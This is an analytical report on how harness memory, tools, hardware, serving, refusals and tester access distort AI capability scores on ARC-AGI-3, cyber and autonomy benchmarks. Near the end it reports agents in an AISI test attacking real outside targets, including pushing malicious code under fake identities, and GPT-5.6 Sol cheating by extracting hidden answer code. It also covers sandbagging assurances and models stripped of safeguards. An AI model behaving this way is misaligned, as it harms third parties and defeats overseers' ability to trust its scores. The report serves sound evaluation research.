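By September, the foundation was reporting results from two set-ups. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features to keep hidden reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

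| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At every effort level, the Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost between 34% and 60% less, so matching the two set-ups by spending would not have closed the gap. On the games that Astra solved with both set-ups, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The difference may not be the same on the games that Astra solved only with the Provider Adapter.

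The highest effort setting was the cheapest in both set-ups. A likely reason is that a model that thinks longer before each action needs fewer actions, and so processes the history fewer times. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max", and the "low" run cost about $12,000 more.

Astra also scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but it may also result from how the harness handles memory. The harness carries forward a model's visible replies and discards its hidden reasoning. With reasoning switched off, a model can work through the problem only in its replies, while with low reasoning it does some of that work in the hidden text. The high cost of the run without reasoning fits this explanation, because longer replies make a longer history for the model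 to reread. On the Provider Adapter, which keeps hidden reasoning, "low" scored slightly higher than "none".

Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 points on the Provider Adapter. The range on the Provider Adapter is small partly because scores there start at 96.7% and have almost no room to rise. The 99.9% score is the best of six runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the score at "max", and that the published version gave 99.99%.

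Every run in the table cost more than $10,000, the maximum the foundation's testing policy sets for a run on the semi-private games.

### The case for one minimal interface

ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal interface for all providers gives a like-for-like comparison. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because it provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down.

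The foundation has good reason to be wary of elaborate scaffolds. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The designers had evidently supplied strategies that suited some games and not others, so a high score could reflect their insight more than the model's ability.

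This evidence doesn't count against retained reasoning, because that reasoning contains no human advice about the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet draws the same distinction in a reply that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

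The comparison with people also gives the minimal interface less support than it might seem to. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people and AI models received identical information. But people could remember their plans from one key press to the next. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness.

The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it must write down whatever it wants to remember. Astra is unusually good at this. It invented a compact notation that used a few characters to record the length of each mechanism on the board and the order in which to change them. This skill would be useful for handing over unfinished work. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to understand the games or may have understood them and taken poor notes. OpenAI describes Sol's notes as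 brief, and the jump in Sol's score suggests that it had worked out more than it wrote down.

### The case for each provider's own settings

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the settings its customers use, because its models learned to work with those settings. This argument is strong if the goal is to find out what someone could do with the model, since anyone with access to OpenAI's API, including an attacker, can turn on retained reasoning and compaction. Withholding them when testing whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold would risk underestimating the model for no good reason.

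This argument is weaker for comparing companies, because each developer would decide part of the protocol for its own model and the evaluator would not see what the hidden state contained. It is also hard to say what should count as a provider setting. The ARC-AGI-3 paper expects the best ideas from scaffolds to move behind providers' interfaces, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, and notes that a model might already be using tools there without the evaluator's knowledge. If one company builds a planner or a code interpreter into its service and another sells the same thing as a separate product, a rule that allows "provider settings" would favour the first.

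The Provider Adapter score therefore measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI sells with it. Astra may not have the same advantage over a rival whose own memory features were switched on. Scores of 97% to 100% also now leave too little room to measure differences between strong models.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong together

When OpenAI released Astra, many reports set its 99.9% beside the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the semi-private games in July. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter, so the difference combines a change of model with a change of protocol:

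99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

Astra improves on Sol by 54.9 points on the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points, or 40% of the total, come from giving Astra a different protocol.

The like-for-like figure depends on the Standard harness having stayed the same between the two tests, which it probably did. The foundation's September post mentions no change, and its description of the harness fits both the prompt in the April version of the paper and OpenAI's account in July. But ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes the software as still in beta and contains no change log, so a small unannounced change is possible.

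A comparison on the Provider Adapter would be equally valid, but neither OpenAI's post nor the foundation's gives Sol's score on the semi-private games with retained reasoning. If retaining reasoning raised Sol's score on those games by the same factor as on the public games, Sol would reach about 22%, and Astra would lead by about 77 points. This estimate is rough, but it shows that measured progress from one model to the next could be much larger on one protocol than on the other. The 92-point difference in the mixed comparison is larger than the difference on either protocol.

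Readers can easily make the same mistake with the foundation's own figures. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for Sol and 99.95% for Astra in the same column without naming the harness, although the foundation promises in its testing policy to label every result clearly.

OpenAI's July result led to a similar mix-up. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for Anthropic's model. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's own set-up, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the official set-up. If Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, it would be behind Opus 5. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at "high" effort because it had little time.

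Converting scores between the public and semi-private games is risky because the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, while its testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper's description.

### Other companies' models

Testing whether the Standard harness favours one company would require running several companies' models in both set-ups. No such experiment has been found, nor has any Claude, Gemini or Grok run that ARC Prize clearly labels as Provider Adapter. The foundation's results list gives 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these may be Provider Adapter scores, but the list doesn't label them as such.

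The official set-up may not have treated Sol and Opus 5 alike in July. The Decoder raises the possibility that the foundation called OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Opus 5 may have kept some of its reasoning between actions while Sol lost all of it. Opus 5's lead of 30.2% to 7.8% would then come partly from a difference in memory, even though both models had the same prompt.

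Opus 5's official score also seems to be far below what the model could do. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed every level of 25 games in Strands, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Strands gave the model a complete log of the game and tools to search the log and write programs. Its published code starts a new agent for each round of planning, so what the model learned is kept mainly in files. A good written record may therefore largely substitute for retained reasoning, though the tools may also account for much of the gain. The developers were promoting their own product, and their score is not comparable with the 30.2% on the semi-private games.

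### What this means for cyber and autonomy tests

Losing memory could do similar damage in a cyber test. Suppose a model finds a password in a configuration file and reasons that it probably also opens the backup server. Before trying it, the model checks whether the server is online. If the scaffold discards the model's reasoning, the password is still in the history, but the idea of trying it on the backup server is gone. If the scaffold later deletes the oldest messages, the password disappears too. Cybench's scaffold keeps only the last three exchanges, so it could delete the password within minutes.

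The effect may be smaller on cyber tests than on ARC-AGI-3. A cyber test usually gives credit for reaching the goal, whereas ARC-AGI-3 squares the penalty for every repeated action. A model with a command line can also save its findings in a file or reread a configuration file. But repeated work uses up the token budget, and a model that has forgotten why it took a step may never return to it.

The ARC-AGI-3 results don't establish how often evaluations of cyber attack and autonomy discard hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI says it has traced low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause, but doesn't name the benchmark. AISI's study of token budgets used compaction, which avoids simple deletion, but a scaffold can use compaction without retaining reasoning, or retain reasoning without compaction. An evaluator who reports only that every model had the same scaffold and 50 million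 tokens leaves out whether each model had access to its earlier plans.

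## Tools, sandbox hardware and model serving

Even when its reasoning is retained, a model can fail a task because it lacks a necessary tool, its machine runs out of memory, or its hosting company cuts off its answers.

### Having a tool and knowing how to use it

A model can have access to a tool without knowing what it returns, and can learn this from documentation without having practised with the tool in training. For example, a model given a scanner that lists the services running on a machine, but no documentation, has to guess the scanner's options. A model that has read the manual can run the scanner correctly, and one that trained with it is also more likely to know when a scan is worth the tokens.

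The clearest recent experiment on access to tools comes from *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. On 72 of the problems, the researchers removed tools from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash and kept the budget at $200 per problem. The tools included a build tool that checks a whole project, a REPL that runs fragments of code, and Loogle, which searches a library of existing results.

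| Tools available | Gemini solved | Sol solved | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (average of three runs) | 37.3 | 43.3 | 6 |
| All except Loogle | 35 | 44 | 9 |
| All except the REPL | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| All except build | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| All except the REPL and build | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Sol's lead ranges from 0 to 15 problems, although both models had the same tools in every row. Without the build tool, Gemini solved about 13 fewer problems and Sol about 4 fewer. Each condition with missing tools was run only once, but with all the tools, neither model's total varied by more than two problems between runs, so the difference is probably real. When both the REPL and the build tool were missing, neither model could check its work, and the test could hardly distinguish them. A cyber test without a working command line would be similarly uninformative.

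Extra tools can also reverse a ranking. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested six models on ordinary office and programming tasks on a desktop computer. In one condition, the models could only use the mouse and keyboard. In the other, they could also call ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes at least four actions by mouse but only one with a tool. With a limit of 15 steps, the average success rates over three runs were:

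| Model | Mouse and keyboard | With added tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | 13.1 |
| o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% | 31.3% | 5.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% | 15.8% | 4.4 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% | 32.0% | 4.1 |

Without the tools, Qwen2.5-VL beat o3 and Gemini, but with them it lost to both. With a limit of 50 steps, o3 and Gemini still gained 12 to 14 points from the tools while Qwen2.5-VL gained less than one, so the step limit doesn't explain the reversal. The gains may be unusually large because Jia and colleagues built some of the tools from o3's own solutions to the benchmark's tasks, although reviewers removed tools that suited only one task.

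What agents are told about their tools can also affect their scores. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), agents called tools by writing code, and information about what each tool returns changed the results by up to 40 points for two of the three agents. Jia and colleagues found that Gemini's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when they listed all 158 tools instead of only those for the current application.

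Giving a model tools can lower its accuracy. On 50 hard puzzles in *TopoBench* (2026), accuracy was 40% without tools and 26% with tools that only made moves and displayed the board. Adding a tool that summarised the state of the board in numbers raised accuracy to 42%.

None of these results separates practice with a tool from general ability. An evaluator could separate them by testing each model twice with the same tool, once with its usual commands and once with invented commands and full documentation. If one model's score fell much further than the others' with the invented commands, familiarity probably accounted for more of its original score.

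### General and specialist tools

In a cyber test, the general tools are usually a command line and a Python interpreter. Specialist tools include vulnerability scanners and programs that analyse compiled code.

General tools overlap, so removing one may change little. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives further results from the exercise in which government institutes simulated different token limits on two cyber benchmarks. Testers removed either the command-line tools or the Python tool from two anonymous models, and neither change had a significant effect overall. The models worked around the missing tool by running Python from the command line or commands from Python. One model coped less well than the other without the command line, and both used many more tokens when they lost a tool, so they could fail under a tight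 token limit.

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested models on five web applications with 118 known weaknesses. Frontier models found 4% to 8% of the weaknesses with general tools, and 10% to 19% with specialist ones (a browser-control tool and a professional security tool). The researchers attribute the low scores to a lack of systematic method, which fits the distinction between having a tool and knowing how to use it. But they also develop their own specialised security models and use the result to argue for them, so the result needs independent confirmation.

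Removing a specialist toolkit can also remove other software the agent uses. *OpenSage* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a security toolkit with a plain terminal on 300 cyber tasks. The experiment also removed the software that let the agent create and manage its own tools, because the toolkit depended on it. A change in score would therefore measure the combined value of the toolkit and that software.

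*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, with and without web search and code execution. The benefit of these tools varied by model and task, but on tasks involving DNA sequences, they narrowed the gap between the models' scores. A short program can search a long sequence exactly, so each model's accuracy at copying sequences matters less.

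### Internet access

Internet access lets a model look up documentation, download software and read about recently discovered security weaknesses. Real attackers can do the same, so an offline test may understate what they could achieve. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped especially with questions about research papers, patents and clinical trials, though models still struggled to extract data from specialised databases.

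The internet may also contain the answers. Contestants often publish solutions to capture-the-flag tasks after a competition, and a model that finds one needs much less skill to get the flag. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. Search results may reveal the benchmark's name, a page may reveal a question's context, or a page may give the answer. Internet access therefore favors the model that searches better. It can also exaggerate progress between model generations, because more solutions may be online by the time the newer model takes the test.

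Blocking the internet can break tasks that need it. Seah and colleagues used a language model to scan the logs of Intercode, the easier cyber benchmark, and it flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. They counted a task as hard if its success rate was below 50%, so some may have been hard only because the sandbox was offline. In one, the machine couldn't find the address of a file that opened normally in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

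As a compromise, evaluators can give every model the same frozen copy of documentation and software packages. Evaluators who need the live internet can block known solution pages and record every page a model visits, but Epoch AI warns that block lists need constant maintenance. Live services also change between tests. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real tool servers, lists this among its limitations.

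### Memory limits

Even an offline sandbox needs hardware to run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with one Claude model and one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that come with recommended amounts of memory and processing power.

The software that runs a sandbox usually has one setting for the amount of memory it guarantees and another for the amount at which it kills the sandbox. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. It then compared six configurations, from this strict one (1x) to no limit.

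| | 1x to 3x | 3x to no limit | 1x to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | 2.1% to 0.5% | 5.8% to 0.5% |
| Change in success rate | within noise (p = 0.40) | almost +4 points | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

A p-value below 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred experiments.

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, and most of the runs it saved from crashing still failed the task. Beyond that, scores rose faster than the crash rate fell. Going from 3x to no limit raised scores by almost 4 points, but even if every crash avoided had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points. The rest must have come from runs that had failed for other reasons. Anthropic attributes this to methods that became possible only with more memory, such as installing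 large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

The same memory limit can lower one model's score more than another's. On a statistics task in Terminal-Bench, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks on a large machine, but A uses methods that need a lot of memory on 20 of those 60 and B does so on only 5. If a smaller machine can't run those methods and neither model finds another way, A scores 40 and B scores 55. A model that switched methods in response to the limit would lose less, so part of such a gap may reflect a real difference in skill.

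Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for its other models, though the size varied, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate, higher kill limit, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests a kill limit of three times the recommended resources. But a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and Anthropic saw scores vary by almost 2 points across moderate settings. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the machines.

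Renting a machine with more memory is easy, so there is little reason to let the result of a threshold test for a dangerous capability depend on whether the sandbox has 4 gigabytes or 16.

### GPUs inside the task

Some evaluations test whether a model can do AI research, such as training another model or making one run faster. In these evaluations, the task's graphics processors (GPUs) limit what any method can achieve.

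Training a standard language model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 83 hours, and eight of them would take a little over 10 hours if they shared the work perfectly. Within a 12-hour limit, an agent with eight GPUs could finish this training, while an agent with one would have to run a smaller experiment.

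Giving an agent more time doesn't always make up for a lack of memory. A common way of training all of a model's parameters needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too much for one 80-gigabyte GPU. An agent with only that GPU has to move some of the data elsewhere, train only part of the model or choose a smaller one. The type of GPU also affects speed, because some chips support faster low-precision arithmetic and code tuned for one chip may be slow on another.

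The same GPU allowance can also suit one agent better than another. If each experiment takes one GPU two hours, eight GPUs allow 40 experiments in 10 hours. An agent that runs them one after another completes five and leaves seven GPUs idle. An agent whose model is served slowly also loses GPU time while it waits for each response.

In *AutoDataBench*, where agents write training tasks for other models, giving Kimi K3 more time changed which material it handled best. To test whether GPUs have a similar effect, an evaluator has to vary the number of GPUs separately from the time limit and record how much GPU capacity each agent uses.

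### The same weights from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies may offer it as a service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. The services differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers raised average speed by about 90% over DeepSeek's own service, which would matter a great deal under a time limit. The researchers, who work for a company that routes requests between providers, didn't compare the quality of the answers.

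Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond scores of several open models run through different providers. It averaged four runs and found differences between providers for every model. It considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in a model's results.

Many of the differences came from errors. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or unfinished answers. Some had lower output limits than they advertised. Several allowed too few output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 to answer GPQA-Diamond properly. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. If a model would answer 75% of questions correctly but 8% of its requests still fail after the retries, it scores 69%. Long agent runs are more vulnerable to these errors. If each call has a 0.1% chance of failing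 permanently and one failure ends the run, about 18% of runs with 200 calls will fail.

The way an evaluator connects to a model can matter even more. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API. Both figures are the companies' own. Laurent and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro scored lower on tasks that supplied sequences as files because its interface didn't accept the right file types.

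Two causes are harder to see in the results. A provider may store the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which rounds them slightly and can change the model's answers. It may also use a faulty chat template, the format that marks which text comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. An outdated template could make a tool's output look like a new instruction.

Epoch AI found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. If this is common, evaluators who test open models soon after release will tend to underestimate them. The developer's own service is a useful reference, but evaluators may not want to send it secret test tasks. In that case, they can first check that another provider reproduces a known score on a public benchmark.

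### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At zero, the model should always choose the token with the highest score, but the same prompt may still produce different answers because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing or how it divides the model among its GPUs. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

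Even at temperature zero, an output token can occasionally differ between runs. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing, a run with 100,000 output tokens has about a 63% chance of at least one change. If the change leads an agent to issue a different command, the agent may end up with a different result, so evaluators still need repeated runs at temperature zero.

Some models don't allow a temperature of zero. Dahiya and colleagues used zero for the other models, but Claude's reasoning mode required a temperature of 1. The same temperature can also produce different amounts of randomness in different models. Seah and colleagues found that one of their models did significantly worse at higher temperatures while the other didn't. They suggest this was because the second model's other settings excluded unlikely tokens.

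### Telling an infrastructure failure from a capability failure

Error messages alone don't reliably show why a run failed. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a machine fault in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's, although both models had the same set-up. Another task asked for a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The mistake was in the task, but a more capable model might have noticed the similarly named file in the folder and continued. In another run, a model kept repeating that the system was unresponsive, which the researchers classed as a failure of reasoning.

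Leaving out every affected task can change a model's score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

A better rule is to find the first action that went wrong and repeat it from the same state, on a working machine that meets the protocol's stated specification:

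| What the log or the repeat shows | How to classify the failure |
|---|---|
| The action now works, and the fault had left the model no reasonable way to continue | Infrastructure failure: run the whole attempt again |
| The action now works, but the model had ignored a working alternative | Undetermined: report the score with and without this run |
| The action fails because the task names a missing file or needs a blocked website | Task fault: correct it and rerun the task for every model |
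| The action exceeds a stated limit on memory, time or output | Failure under this protocol: in a threshold test, try a higher limit |
| The action fails because the model called a nonexistent tool or made a wrong command | Capability failure |

The evaluator should apply this rule without knowing which model produced the log. Otherwise, a favoured model could get more second chances than its rival.

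## Refusals, test access and cheating

Two models with the same scaffold, tools, budget and working machines can still differ in whether they attempt the task. A model that refuses to attack a server scores zero, the same as a model that can't. A comparison can also mislead if the tester received an unusual version of one model, or if one model reached the right answers by cheating.

### How refusals enter the score

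OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores with and without an adjustment for refusals. One of its biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as a warning threshold. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%). When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%).

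Astra is above the threshold only if it can correctly answer at least ten of the 16 questions it refused. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, so it may well be able to, unless it tends to refuse harder questions. On two other biology tests, the same adjustment added 4 to 7 points but did not move Astra across the threshold.

OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, which a threshold test needs. But the score is a poor basis for comparing models, because a model that refuses more gains more from the adjustment. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large increase in some reported scores to safety training.

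In this invented example, two models each know the answers to 70% of the questions. Model A refuses 5% of the questions and model B refuses 30%, whether or not they know the answer.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 66.5% | 49% | A by 17.5 |
| Count as correct | 71.5% | 79% | B by 7.5 |
| Leave out | 70% | 70% | neither |

Excluding refusals gives the right answer here only because refusals are unrelated to question difficulty. Real models presumably refuse the most hazardous questions most often, and those may also be the hardest.

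In a long cyber task, a model can refuse at any step. If each of 32 steps carried a 2% chance of a refusal that ended the run, about 48% of runs would end that way. To the evaluator, these runs would look much like runs in which the model got stuck partway through the attack.

### Three versions of the same model

One remedy is to test a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, runs classifiers (separate filters that look for dangerous use) and investigates abuse afterwards. Switching off the classifiers therefore leaves the trained refusals in place.

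| Version | Safeguards that remain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Trained refusals and classifiers | What can an ordinary customer do with it now? |
| Filters off | Trained refusals | What could someone do if the classifiers failed? |
| Trained not to refuse | Neither, ideally | What could someone do after getting past every safeguard? |

A threshold test needs a model without harmlessness training, or something close to it, because users may find ways around the safeguards after release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this a "helpful-only" model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Its skills may differ slightly from the public model's because its training is different. An evaluator can check this by running both models on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

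Comparing one company's helpful-only model with another's public model would mix a difference in capability with a difference in safeguards. The labels on these versions also need explaining. METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't define "railfree" in its post or specify which version produced the published estimates.

### A cyber test with the filters off

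AISI switches off developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most a model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks, with the classifiers off and open internet access. AISI notes that the public can't get the models in this configuration, so the test is better evidence of the models' underlying ability than of what customers could do with them.

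In runs with fewer safeguards, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that were not part of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

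The two rates do not reliably measure how the models differ. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. A faulty prompt in some runs also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope.

A model willing to attack targets outside the simulated network has more ways to finish a task. If it succeeds that way, its score reflects that willingness as well as its skill at attacking that network. A real attacker might welcome this willingness, but a score that includes it no longer measures the capability the evaluator set out to compare.

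### What testers can see and for how long

AISI could switch off the classifiers because the developers trusted it to do so. Other testers often get less. Charnock and colleagues separate access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
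|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers and reasoning, with classifiers on or off, and use a helpful-only version | System prompt, available tools, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the tester's own data, control how it picks tokens and see their probabilities | Settings used when the model runs, methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
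| AL3, "white-box" | Examine and change the model's internal states, train it towards a goal the tester defines | Full internal test reports, detailed make-up of the training data, scaffold design | More than 20 business days |

Testers' actual access can fall short of even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues note that external testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them.

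Suppose an evaluator has four weeks with model A and one week with model B. With A, the evaluator has time to find broken tasks, adapt the scaffold and rerun attempts that failed for odd reasons. With B, there is only time for one pass through the tasks using the standard scaffold. Even if the two final runs have the same token budget, B's score is likely to understate its capabilities more than A's. A company that gives testers less time could make its model look less capable, and therefore safer, than a rival's.

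Access to a model's reasoning has a similar effect, because it helps a tester distinguish a refusal from a failure. This access can depend on the tester as well as the company. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but Apollo could not, so Apollo compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

Nobody has measured how many points a model gains when testers move from one of these access levels to the next. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. They argue that deeper access makes dangerous capabilities harder to miss, but the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models. They know of no external evaluator that has tried these methods on a closed model.

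### When the name stays the same but the model changes

A developer may keep training a model after testing has begun, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. AISI ran two such checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier one succeeded in three of ten runs and the later one in six.

Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. But the later checkpoint also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

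The choice of checkpoint can also affect a ranking. GPT-5.5, with three successes in ten, tied with the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint and trailed the later one. If a table lists only "Mythos Preview", readers can't tell which checkpoint GPT-5.5 is being compared with.

METR dealt with several changes during its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, it learned that the second was the final version, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. More time does not fully solve this problem, since a developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation.

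Models can change after release. OpenAI warns that its system card's scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. An evaluator who takes a model's scores from an older report and a newer one may therefore be comparing different versions under the same name.

### What METR asks developers to confirm

Testers can't learn everything about a model from its answers, so METR also asks the developer for assurances. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had told METR about any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and that the measured capabilities fitted the trend it expected from the increase in training compute.

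OpenAI also said that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed. METR relied on these statements because it checked the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

These assurances reduce the chance that METR missed a large, known improvement. METR could still have missed techniques that help moderately or that OpenAI had not discovered. It did not independently verify the assurances, and it worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If another company had given no such assurances, METR would have had less reason to think it had found that company's best elicitation methods, even with the same scaffold and budget.

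### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was a much larger problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

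METR estimated Sol's 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It believes Sol is not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

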